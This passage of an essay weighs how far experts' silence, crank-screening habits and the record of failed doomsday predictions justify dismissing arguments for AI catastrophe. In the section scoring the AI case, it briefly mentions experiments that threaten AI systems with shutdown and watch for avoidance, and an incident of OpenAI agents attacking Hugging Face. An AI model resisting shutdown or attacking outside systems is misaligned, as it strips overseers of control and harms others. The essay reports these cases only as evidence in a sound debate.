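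He has a point, since journal referees might have found these errors before the scenario reached a large audience. But a blogger found them without a journal, which suggests that people check a forecast once it becomes famous. The errors also concern how soon AI will become very capable, and Carlsmith's premises about unintended aims and power-seeking do not depend on that timing.

Some of Cowen's critics replied that models did exist, naming Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's work on the pace of AI progress, David Roodman's on long-run economic growth and Robin Hanson's on automation. Others noted that these models end with a transformed economy, not with AI killing anyone. For that last step, the critics offered Carlsmith's six premises. A doubter can see from these what he would have to deny, but he cannot test them against past data as he could a model of an epidemic. It is unclear what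 model of an unprecedented event would have satisfied Cowen.

### Whose job it was to check

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, at first took experts' silence as evidence against the AI catastrophe argument but later changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalls that when he first came across the argument in 2007, he wondered why hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed concerned. He guessed that the experts had strong reasons for their calm and could not be bothered to argue. He thought one such reason might be the distinction between a tool, which gives people information, and an agent, which acts on its own.

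He then got to know AI researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no mainstream field was "the locus of relevant expertise", because the risks combined technical and social questions, matched no recognisable near-term problem and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. So by his account Goldberg's first condition had failed, since there was no body of experts of the kind whose silence had impressed him.

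Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), makes a similar point about predicting when AI will transform the world. The question involves neuroscience, economic growth and the history of hype as well as AI, and no job or credential makes someone an expert on all of it. He compares relying only on AI researchers to asking solar power or oil companies to forecast climate change. He also doubts that the subject fits naturally in universities. Political scientists, for example, study how governments and voters affect each other, which is rather different from predicting who will win the next election.

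A sceptic could reply that academics start new fields when they see something worth studying, so the lack of a field may mean that many of them looked briefly at AI catastrophe and decided it was not. Karnofsky had expected to find good reasons for the silence and says that what he learned changed his view, which is some evidence against the sceptic's explanation. But this is one person's impression, and researchers may be less openly critical with a funder than with one another.

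Karnofsky and his colleagues also tried to get experts to examine their main claims. At first they asked AI researchers and economists, but could not state the claims precisely enough for anyone to refute. They then published technical reports and commissioned outside experts to review most of them. Some reviewers disagreed strongly, but Karnofsky judged that none showed that a report contradicted a clear expert consensus. Unlike in most cases of silence, an outsider here knows that experts examined the claims. But there were few reviewers, and the reports mainly covered when transformative AI might arrive, so they provide little evidence about whether people could control it.

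In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who wants to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus, as climate scientists have. He sympathises, but answers that there may not be time. He also thinks that publicity is the best way to attract people who could find a fatal flaw. Finally, he argues that if everyone ignored claims that lacked a consensus, no true claim could ever gain one. The first answer is only a reason to act early, but the last affects what we can infer from silence. If each expert waits for the others to look, they will all be silent whether the argument is sound or weak, so their silence will be almost no evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

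### Calm people in a smoky room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, has questioned both the reasoning about the banknote and the meaning of calm. He discusses the banknote reasoning in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), starts from the idea of efficient markets and asks where else people should expect others to have already found the good ideas.

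He distinguishes efficiency from two related properties. In an inexploitable system, nobody can profit from correcting an error, even an obvious one. An adequate system already does about as well as its resources allow. House prices, for example, can stay plainly too high for years because it is hard to make money by betting against a house. So an outsider can assume that someone has already corrected an error only if whoever corrects it benefits. Academics compete for posts, grants and citations. If work on AI catastrophe brought none of these, they might have neglected a sound argument, as scientists have neglected some sound warnings in the past.

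Cowen assumed that a good model would bring its author a reward. That was doubtful for much of the 2000s, but it is more plausible now because Open Philanthropy and others fund the work. Weak incentives are therefore a poorer excuse for silence today than in 2007. However, if most of the money comes from people who are already worried, researchers may gain more by supporting the argument than by refuting it. In that case, outsiders can infer less from a shortage of careful refutations than it seems.

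Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, explains calm about AI risk with a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students alone in the room reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Of eight groups of three real students, five did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting. Yudkowsky argues that people respond to a fire alarm because it assures everyone that leaving will not look foolish, although an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He expects that the warning signs about AI will always be open to dispute, so none will give people that assurance.

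The experiment shows that a group's silence can be much weaker evidence than one person's. If someone outside the building starts with a 50% probability that there is smoke in the room, learning that the student inside has not reported any should lower it. A student who is alone stays silent 25% of the time when there is smoke, so, assuming nobody reports smoke when there is none, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 and the probability falls to 20%. A student sitting with the two actors stays silent 90% of the time, so the probability falls only to about 47%.

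Unlike the students in the smoky room, who had only a few minutes, researchers have had years to consider the matter, and they can read in private, where nobody will see them looking worried. The comparison is most convincing for researchers who judge whether the subject is respectable by watching their colleagues.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was very far off. Two panellists stayed quiet. From the audience, he asked for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people hesitantly offered answers. One was a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80% or 90% on a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers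 to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence had not come from any model of future progress. The panellists might also have hesitated because they were being careful, since "very confident" is a demanding phrase and the head of a rival laboratory was present. But an observer would have had no good reason to count the two quiet panellists as part of the consensus.

A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that Yudkowsky gives too little weight to silence. He had argued that people outside the leading project cannot tell how close it is to success. She accepted that a secret laboratory might already have a powerful AI without any published paper suggesting it, but said the absence of such papers was still weak evidence that no laboratory did.

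### How much silence is left

Much of this debate dates from when there was little to read. Even when Cowen complained in 2023, the work of Turner and colleagues and of Carlsmith was already in print, and Swoboda and colleagues and Thorstad have since added to it. The newsletter Faster, Please! also describes an economics paper that calculates how much a rational society should pay to avoid extinction by AI. If people are as averse to risk as research suggests, the acceptable risk is below one in 100,000. Even if they care much less about risk, giving up more than 90% of consumption to avoid extinction could be worthwhile. The paper models how to respond to a risk of a given size, so it does not provide the evidence Cowen said was missing, that the risk is large.

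Economists have also become more vocal about powerful AI. A Cato Institute podcast discusses a statement by hundreds of economists, AI researchers and technology figures, including Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and Cowen. The signatories agree that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, bringing great wealth and large job losses. But an observer should not count signing a statement about jobs and wealth as engaging with the catastrophe argument.

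A listener who lowered her estimate because of the silence should now raise it somewhat, by an amount that depends on who has written. Papers by people who were already worried should move her less than a paper by a sceptic whom the argument had won over, because the worried would probably have published whether or not the argument was sound. Thorstad's paper also ends the silence, but it rejects the argument, and its reasons matter more than the fact that it was published. Someone who can follow the exchange between Carlsmith and Thorstad can judge the premises directly, and after that the earlier silence should affect her estimate very little.

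Field's survey suggests that most AI researchers have not followed the arguments about AI catastrophe. If one of them says she would have heard of a serious argument by now, she does not meet Goldberg's fifth condition, because the arguments are in print and she has not noticed them.

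## How scientists screen out cranks, and AI risk under that screen

Every week, scientists dismiss ideas much like Halima did with her three-second "no". In *The Determinants of Scientific Behaviour* (1978), the applied mathematician Brian Martin describes a school student's letter to a well-known scientist who headed a school of physics. The scientist passed it to a professor, who passed it to a senior postgraduate. A physicist who studied every such letter would have little time left for physics.

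Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, defended this kind of screening as a condition of scientific progress in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He says scientists expect a contribution to be plausible, scientifically valuable and original. Plausibility comes first, because otherwise "cranks, frauds and bunglers" would swamp the journals. Editors therefore refuse some papers merely because their conclusions look wrong given current knowledge. Polanyi admits that this will sometimes suppress good work for a time, but says "these risks have to be taken".

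Polanyi's example is a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published in 1947. Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it up to a hundred electron volts of energy each. If correct, this would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none of them believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating, and they seem to have missed nothing by ignoring them.

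Polanyi also explains why an outsider can trust such dismissals. Each scientist understands only a tiny part of science but can judge work that borders on her own, so chains of overlapping competence connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. AI catastrophe arguments fell into the gap in this network that Karnofsky noticed. In 2010 a computer scientist could judge the claims about software and a philosopher the claims about goals, but few people could judge how the two fitted together, so a dismissal from either was less well grounded than the physicists' dismissal of Rayleigh.

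### The Velikovsky affair

The best-known American test of the practice involved Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* once convinced Scott Alexander. Velikovsky's earlier *Worlds in Collision* (1950) claims that around 1500 BC Jupiter threw off a comet, which swept past Earth several times, parted the Red Sea and became the planet Venus. The historian Steven Shapin writes in the London Review of Books that scientists sent letters urging the publisher, Macmillan, to drop the book, arranged hostile reviews and threatened to boycott Macmillan's textbooks. According to Linda Hall Library's *Immanuel Velikovsky*, few scientists called for the boycott, but they frightened Macmillan into giving the bestseller to Doubleday, which had no textbook division.

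Few of the scientists had worked through Velikovsky's ancient sources. They rejected his story because it required electromagnetic forces that did not exist and comet tails that could drop oil and manna on a desert. In *The growth of science in society*, Polanyi (1967) defended them as he had defended Rayleigh's critics, arguing that scientists have to judge plausibility before they test anything.

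Velikovsky's supporters saw plain prejudice in scientists' reaction to him. Ralph Juergens, in *Minds in Chaos*, stresses that prominent scientists were indignant before the book came out. Alfred de Grazia, in *The Scientific Reception System*, argues that scientists receiving a new book behave much like people anywhere else. Both were partisans, but some of Velikovsky's critics had qualms too. Albert Einstein thought the book was crazy, but he also thought it was evil to press a publisher to suppress it. His distinction matters because Polanyi's argument justifies declining to examine a claim and keeping it out of a journal. The argument does much less to justify stopping the public from reading about the claim, since a boycott, unlike a hostile review, gives readers nothing to weigh.

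Another dispute was over how much a record of rejections proves. Isaac Asimov called Velikovsky an "exoheretic", a heretic from outside the scientific profession, and held that such people are never right and so need not be taken seriously. *Some Should Not Be Heard*, a 1977 review in The Harvard Crimson, objected that if nobody takes exoheretics seriously, nobody can say that they are never right. It preferred the sociologist Norman Storer's defence, that scientists use their time better in the long run if they reject claims from non-scientific sources out of hand. A researcher could defend dismissing AI catastrophe arguments the same way, but a defence based only on time is no evidence about the danger.

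Formal tests did not identify Velikovsky as a crank. As Shapin points out, his book was full of references, and he made specific predictions about the temperature of Venus and radio signals from Jupiter, some of which his supporters could later present as confirmed. When someone asked Einstein how scientists can recognise a crank by inspection, he replied, "There is no objective test." Scientists could reject Velikovsky's story because it contradicted a well-tested theory of how planets move. No comparable theory describes how very capable AI systems will behave, so a researcher who finds AI catastrophe implausible has weaker grounds for that judgement.

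Velikovsky also thought the ancient disasters had so scarred humanity that people repressed the memory, and he counted scientists' anger at his work as a symptom. Yudkowsky uses the smoky room experiment to explain why people stay calm about AI, and a worried reader could make the same mistake with that explanation. Calm may well be poor evidence of safety, but anyone who treated it as a sign of danger would be impossible to correct.

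### Two checklists

Later scientists wrote down their rules of thumb. The mathematical physicist John Baez, in *The Crackpot Index* (1998), starts each would-be revolutionary in physics at minus five points, then adds 10 for each new term used without a proper definition, 20 for each use of science fiction as if it were fact and 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo. The highest penalty, 50 points, is for a revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions. According to the reprint *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*, Baez learned the signs by moderating a physics newsgroup, a job he eventually gave up.

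Scott Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), asks how someone can decide within ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He had just declined to read a paper claiming a fast method for telling whether two networks have the same structure. Three commenters thought the paper looked good before its flaw came to light. Some of his signs are superficial, such as not using TeX, the typesetting program mathematicians favour. Others take knowledge to spot, such as an approach that conflicts with a proven impossibility result or would also yield something much stronger that is false. He calls the last sign, techniques too weak for the problem, the slipperiest and often the decisive one. He compares it to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then being told you are in Beijing. You can see Chinese signs,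 but you know you never crossed an ocean.

A commenter said that one genuine breakthrough, a fast method for checking whether a number is prime, failed three of the ten tests. Aaronson disagreed, because he had seen in the paper both a big new idea and a reason nobody had thought of it earlier. They applied the same list and reached different results, so the list seems to work best for a reader who already knows the field.

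### Scoring the AI case

Aaronson deliberately leaves out who wrote a paper, because judging by that risks elitism, but most people start with the author. A non-specialist could check for six signs of a crank: an outsider as author, a grand conclusion, a private vocabulary, no formal publication, no testable predictions and a devoted following.

| Sign | Around 2010 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
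| Outsider author | Largely present | Gone |
| Grand conclusion | Present | Present |
| Private vocabulary | Present | Partly present |
| Little formal publication | Largely present | Mostly gone |
| No testable prediction | Present | Partly present |
| Devoted following | Present, small | Present, large |

In 2010 the most prominent advocate was Yudkowsky, who had no university degree and worked at a small institute he had helped to found. He wrote mostly on blogs, for readers who shared terms such as "Friendly AI". Even then, AI risk only partly fit the profile of a crank theory. Bostrom was at Oxford, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had presented a paper on the drives of AI systems at a conference in 2008, and the statistician I. J. Good had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. But a busy researcher who glanced at the subject would more likely have come across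 the blogs.

Of the signs scientists use to screen out cranks, authorship has changed the most for AI risk. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman thinks predictions of doom are irresponsible, but his *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) begins with the hundreds of top AI researchers who signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing doesn't show that a researcher has engaged with the arguments, but nobody can now call the claim an outsider's. Philosophers also argue about AI risk in refereed journals, and the paper by Swoboda and colleagues appeared in *Ethics and Information Technology*. Sceptics seldom write in journals, so they do worse on publication.

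The vocabulary of AI risk has only partly spread. "Alignment" now appears in job titles, but "instrumental convergence" is still a specialist term, judging by Field's survey.

Predictions are harder to score. Instrumental convergence implies that people should sometimes catch capable agents avoiding shutdown. Nobody could check this on the systems that existed in 2010, but experimenters can now give a system a task, threaten to switch it off and watch what it does. Both sides can also argue about real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But nobody can test in advance whether such behaviour would lead to humanity permanently losing power. Klainerman makes a related complaint about self-improvement. He writes that existing systems improve parts of themselves under human direction, and that those who predict an explosion need to explain how the process would sustain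 itself and produce new concepts. He compares the task to making a living cell, where chemists can produce many components but cannot get them to keep one another going.

A grand conclusion and a devoted following remain, but they differ as evidence. A reader who starts from a low probability because the conclusion is extreme has already counted the first sign and should not count it again. Signs that share a cause can also be double-counted. An author who works outside universities will tend to publish informally, invent his own terms and gather his own readers. Five independent signs that each halve the odds that a claim is sound would lower its probability from 20% to under 1%, but if all five follow from the author being an outsider, they should lower it only to about 11%.

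Aaronson's missing-ocean test is more searching than any of the six. The catastrophe argument starts from the ordinary observation that people cannot state exactly what they want, and ends with humanity permanently losing control. A reader may well feel like a passenger who is told she has reached Beijing after a drive round the block. To say what hard part is missing, she has to examine the argument's steps, as Thorstad did with power-seeking. That turns a vague impression into an objection that defenders can answer.

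### When strangeness counts

Yudkowsky argues in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007) that treating whatever seems bizarre as improbable is often sound, but becomes a bias when people let it override better evidence. It is hard for people to tell which of these they are doing, because a perpetual motion machine and a heavier-than-air flying machine can seem equally absurd.

How much a claim's strangeness should count against it depends on how often true claims of that kind sound strange. In a field with a well-tested theory, they seldom do to someone who knows the theory. If 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones strike a physicist as absurd, her reaction should lower her probability for a claim from 10% to about 0.6%. But many true predictions about technology several decades away would have sounded absurd too. If the figures for such predictions are 90% and 70%, the same reaction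 should lower the probability only from 10% to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but the two cases do differ, and a researcher can tell which one she is in by trying to name the established fact that the claim would violate. If she can say only that it sounds like a film, she is reacting to its unfamiliarity.

Some claims that sounded strange in 2010 no longer do. Klainerman reports that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize Problems, in September 2026, and hundreds of further manuscripts in October. Mathematicians still have to check whether the results are correct. But he accepts that machines now prove hard theorems, and his doubts are about what he thinks such proofs leave out. Researchers who rejected the whole AI risk argument because they thought machines would never do advanced research no longer have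 that reason, though this doesn't affect the objection that such machines would not turn on people.

A person can also accept strange premises and reject the conclusion for other reasons. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, expected copies of human brains to run on computers and do most of the world's work. He still doubted that one AI project would suddenly outstrip everyone else, because past innovations had mostly spread among many firms.

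### The charge of being a cult

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the AI risk movement a cult in the long tradition of apocalyptic cults. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a more historical criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence back to twentieth-century eugenics through seven overlapping movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism (the project of enhancing humans with technology), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously).

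Defenders reply that this is the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from. They are partly right. Suppose a man who sells flood insurance tells a homeowner that her street will flood. His job doesn't make a flood less likely, but he would say the same about any street, so his word should barely affect what she believes. If he also gives her a map of past river levels, she can check it, and his job matters less, though it still matters a little because he chose which map to bring.

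Something similar holds for a movement. If people who come to doubt the danger tend to leave, the agreement of those who stay is very weak evidence, and it would be a mistake to count it as many separate judgments. If members spend years improving the case for danger and nobody puts equal effort into the case against, a reader who can't find a flaw has still seen only one side's best work. Neither point bears on whether Carlsmith's fourth premise is true. Andreessen's view can be discounted in the same way, because he invests in AI companies. But he also asked in his essay what testable hypothesis the worriers have, and that is a good question regardless of who asks it.

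Gebru and Torres apply their history both to people who want to build artificial general intelligence as quickly as possible and to those who fear it, so bad intellectual origins would discredit the optimists as much as the worried. They also argue that a system meant to do everything is unsafe to build because it cannot be tested as engineers test a bridge. That argument is about AI itself, so a reader can assess it without the history. Swoboda and colleagues count Gebru among critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from pressing current issues, which could be true whether or not the danger is real.

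Yudkowsky anticipated the charge in *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult* (2007). He argued that any group with an unusual goal, even a good one, drifts towards cultish habits unless its members keep working against the drift. If so, cultish habits appear around true and false claims alike, and are almost no evidence about whether a claim is true. The argument is convenient for the founder of a movement, and some causes drift further than others. Still, Klainerman unintentionally supports it. He fears that AI protest will become "intensely vocal and moralizing", like climate activism, but the behaviour of climate activists has no effect on how much the planet warms.

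Shapin suggests a subtler warning sign, which he calls hyperscience. People who expect to be called pseudoscientists often praise openness, scepticism and method more loudly than working scientists do. He admits that the sign is imperfect. It fits the early AI risk community uncomfortably well, since its members called themselves rationalists and wrote at length about correct reasoning. So an outsider has reason to check their arguments more carefully than their tone would lead her to, and in 2026 she can do so from the published literature, without relying on the community.

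### How often the screen is wrong

Aaronson remarks that mathematicians are lucky because they eventually learn whether a proof is correct, and so whether their rules of thumb worked. He estimates that the typesetting test catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. At first he could name only two false positives, though readers soon added another. experimentalmath.info's *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) recommends such tests after two claimed proofs of famous conjectures had failed. Outside mathematics, rules of thumb are harder to check because nobody keeps a record of the letters that scientists threw away.

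The screen's known mistakes are mostly delays in accepting sound claims. According to an account of Polanyi's thought quoted by Mars Hill Audio, Max Planck's quantum theory took eleven years to win final acceptance, and Polanyi's own discovery about how gases stick to surfaces took longer. The Caltech magazine Engineering and Science once grouped continental drift with Atlantis and Velikovsky, as events that were variously disproven, proven or still in doubt. Geologists now accept that the continents move. These cases show that the screen stops some sound claims, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because people remember the outsiders who were proved right and forget the rest.

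For a rough estimate, suppose that 10 of 1,000 unorthodox claims are sound, and that a screen stops 98% of the false claims and 40% of the sound ones. It stops about 970 false claims and 4 sound ones, and lets through about 20 false and 6 sound. More than 99% of its rejections are correct, even though it rejects two-fifths of the sound claims. A scientist would be foolish to give up the screen because it saves so much work. Reading all 1,000 claims at ten hours each would take 10,000 hours, while spending ten minutes on each and then fully reading the 26 that pass would take about 430.

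With these figures, failing the screen multiplies the odds of a claim by about 0.4. A researcher who gave the AI catastrophe argument a 10% chance of being right in 2010, and then saw it fail, should have lowered her estimate to about 4%. If she still bases her survey answers on that quick look, she is judging an outsider's blog posts, although the argument now has different authors, some experiments and a literature. She could screen it again in ten minutes, and it would probably pass this time. But she should not raise her estimate much, because almost any claim backed by professors and journals passes, whether or not it is sound.

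## The record of failed doomsday predictions

Halima called the risk overstated partly because people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong. A careful version of this point is one of the better reasons to doubt an AI catastrophe argument without studying it. The blog Cold Button Issues describes a version by Ryan Briggs, who observed that people have often forecast that the world would be transformed, or destroyed by gods, and that no such forecast is known to have come true.

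A doubter can strengthen the argument by granting that many of these forecasters were intelligent and convinced other intelligent people. If convincing cases for doom keep appearing and doom never follows, people must be able to make such cases even when there is no danger. Someone who meets a new case should therefore start from the record of failed predictions, however persuasive the case feels.

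The record supplies a base rate, which is how often something happens among similar cases. The set of cases that someone counts as similar is the reference class. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that turns such a record into a probability, even for something that has never happened:

chance that the next case succeeds = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (cases so far + 2)

If all 200 past forecasts of human extinction have failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%. The 200 is a round number, but Daily Friend's *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021), an opinion piece, mentions that Wikipedia listed 190 forecasts of the apocalypse.

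Laplace's rule makes two doubtful assumptions. It initially treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so it would have given the first prophet of doom a 50% chance of being right. That makes 0.5% look too high. It also treats the forecasts as independent, but when a prophet revises his date five times, the five added failures are hardly five separate pieces of evidence. If the 200 forecasts are worth only 50 independent ones, the estimate rises to about 2%.

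### Which cases are similar

The choice of reference class matters much more than either assumption. According to the Daily Friend, Wikipedia also listed 53 predictions of the Second Coming of Christ, 48 of them for dates that had passed. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) describes about eight popular fears since 1918 that technology would destroy civilisation, from aerial bombing to global warming. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 public warnings about the health risks of technology, and 18 proved valid, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources.

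People who worry about AI often prefer a fifth class. In a 2025 book review on Astral Codex Ten, his blog, Scott Alexander summarises the basic case for danger by noting that humans' greater intelligence let them replace chimps and other animals, so a more intelligent AI might replace humans. Laplace's rule gives wildly different answers for these classes:

| Reference class | Came true | Chance for the next case |
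|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the Second Coming whose dates have passed | 0 of 48 | 2% |
| Forecasts of the end of the world | 0 of 200 | 0.5% |
| Popular fears since 1918 that technology would destroy civilisation | 0 of 8 | 10% |
| Public warnings about technology and health, 1948–1971 | 18 of 31 | 58% |
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | 1 of 1 | 67% |

The 10% and the 67% mean very little because both come from short lists, so they mostly reflect the rule's starting estimate of 50%. The 58% is based on more cases, but Mazur counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, which is a much lower standard than a real threat of human extinction.

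Some critics call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", since each side can choose a class that supports its view. One way to resolve it is to ask why the past cases turned out as they did and whether the same cause is at work now. Last year's Christmas shopping is a good guide to this year's because the same person is going to similar shops. Predictions of the Second Coming failed because nothing was going to cause it on the predicted date. Carlsmith's argument relies on training methods and commercial incentives, so it doesn't fail for that reason. But the prophets and the AI forecasters are all human, and if people are drawn to stories about the end of the world, that could mislead a computer scientist as easily as a preacher. The failed predictions are therefore good evidence about human judgment, but not about what machines will do.

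The philosopher Neil Levy sorts forecasts by how many experts believed them (*Dreaming of the end of the world*, Uehiro Oxford Institute, 2024). The biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass starvation in the 1970s attracted enormous attention, but relatively few experts said he had convinced them. Almost no expert in that decade predicted an ice age, although people now often cite it as a failed scientific prophecy. If Levy is right, these famous failures belong to a different class from warnings that many experts share.

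The warning about AI looks more like a shared one, since hundreds of prominent researchers signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But Levy's distinction is useful only if the experts' support is evidence about the danger, and a signature alone doesn't show that the signatory evaluated the premises.

### Coffee and chain reactions

Doubters often cite a single failed alarm instead of a long record. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. Alexander criticized this kind of argument in an essay on Astral Codex Ten, calling the coffee scare the "coffeepocalypse". He says those who use the argument seem surprised by the obvious reply that people have also worried about things that did happen.

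He tries several charitable readings of the coffee story. It may be meant to show that most technologies turn out fine, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or it may be meant to show that the world never ends, but nobody said that coffee would end it. Those who feared overpopulation expected many deaths rather than extinction, and some predictions of mass death, such as those about the Second World War and AIDS, came true.

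Alexander then notices that he has admired an argument of the same form. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. A hostile listener could reduce this to "experts were wrong once, so they are wrong about AI". Alexander concedes that Russell's argument is hardly better than the coffee argument. At most, either story refutes people who claim complete certainty, and few people do.

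Both stories are weak evidence because the speaker chose them. Suppose a listener knows of fifty past alarms and wonders whether 10% or 90% of such alarms are false. Someone who looks for a false one will almost certainly find it in either case, so his example has a likelihood ratio of about 1. If he had drawn one alarm at random and it had proved false, the ratio would be 9 in favour of 90%. Alexander grants that a random example would carry some weight, but he thinks we have so much other evidence about what is dangerous that one more case would hardly matter.

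A charitable listener could take the coffee panic as a reminder that people have also panicked over marijuana, video games and much else. Alexander replies that people have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions before the First World War. Anyone who uses "people panic too easily" as a rule has to show that panics are more common than neglected dangers, and he thinks nobody has done so and perhaps nobody could.

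He asks for slightly more than a listener needs. To decide how seriously to take an alarm, she needs to know what share of alarms prove true. Dangers that nobody warned about don't affect that share, though they do affect how much comfort she should take when there is no alarm. But he is right that she needs a count, and that a few memorable stories cannot provide one.

In the 2025 review, Alexander is kinder to the doubters. He accepts that people need some general rule for dismissing speculative dangers, because without one they would have upended society dozens of times for disasters that never came. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led governments to sterilise millions of people by force. But the habit of dismissing speculative dangers also left countries unprepared for Covid while the virus was still mostly in China. Alexander admits that he dismisses warnings about falling sperm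 counts after a fairly shallow look, much as others dismiss warnings about AI.

### Two histories of alarm

Landau-Taylor's essay contains the fullest case that fears of AI belong to a pattern of fears about technology. He finds almost no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before the First World War, although railways and factories had already transformed ordinary life. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918 politicians and writers suddenly began to fear that new weapons would end civilisation, and similar fears have since arisen about other technologies.

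Landau-Taylor describes how doomsday fears usually develop. Intellectuals identify a process that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is often sound. Some of them then use much looser assumptions to describe it happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original reasoning. He thinks that AI fears have followed this course so far, and that their weak point is the move from saying a catastrophe is possible to saying it will happen soon.

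This is a good account of how alarms spread, but a true alarm could spread in the same way. Landau-Taylor accepts this and writes that people should judge each prediction on its technical merits. Some of the failures he counts are also doubtful. Industrial pollution did not ruin the planet, but by his own account rich countries required factories to clean up, and manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Some of those warnings may look false now because people acted on them. He also argues that computer models of nuclear winter have held up badly, citing the smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 and from Canadian wildfires in 2017. That is evidence against the models, but the forecast was about the aftermath of a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one. Ehrlich's prediction of famines is a much clearer failure, because he set a ten-year deadline that has passed.

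In October 2025 the blogger algon33 defended the opposite view in an essay called "The Doomers Were Right". People warned that machines would put textile workers out of work, coffee houses would breed revolution and books would weaken memory, and algon33 argues that all of these things happened. The blogger admits that the doomsayers were not wholly right, because they expected ruin and the changes also brought benefits that, in the blogger's view, outweighed the losses.

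Readers objected that the essay hand-picks its examples. One pointed out that people had also warned that Dungeons & Dragons would lead players to Satanism, which remains a tiny religion. The essay also scores forecasts generously. For example, it credits a warning that coffee houses would destroy the social order on the grounds that revolutionaries met in them. Almost all the examples concern jobs, morals and habits, where observers can disagree about whether a change is ruin or progress. Extinction is not open to interpretation in this way, so even if every example were correct, the record of extinction forecasts would be unchanged.

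### Counting the warnings

A fair count needs a rule for choosing cases that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Mazur came fairly close to this by taking his 31 cases from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, who had collected public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971. Decades of later research could then show which of the fears were justified. According to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, the cases included thalidomide, asbestos, the pesticide DDT and the flavouring MSG.

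Mazur also looked for signs that distinguished the 18 valid warnings from the 13 false ones. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. A warning was more likely to be true if it appeared on its own rather than amid a run of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Someone who dismisses AI risk because newspapers hype it is therefore relying on a sign that did not distinguish true warnings from false ones in Mazur's sample.

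The sample is small and contains only warnings that became public controversies, so it omits the many that nobody noticed. Some cases also do not fit the rules. Rachel Carson, who wrote the most influential warning about DDT, was working as a writer, not a research scientist, and her book followed other chemical scares.

A larger count seems at first to favour the worried even more. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a danger that did not exist. They found 88 alleged cases and accepted only four:

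- the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
- measures against a disease of corn, southern leaf blight

They judged that about a third of the 88 were real risks and that the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

Hansen and Tickner's count does not show that only about 5% of alarms are false, because they counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave high confidence that there was no danger. They left out the scare over coffee causing pancreatic cancer because no government regulated coffee. Most of the 88 cases came from a few books, including Mazur's, so the two counts overlap.

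Researchers also disagree about which alarms were false. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) gave an earlier version of the count. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) replied that it called risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. Such criteria would hide false alarms even if there were many.

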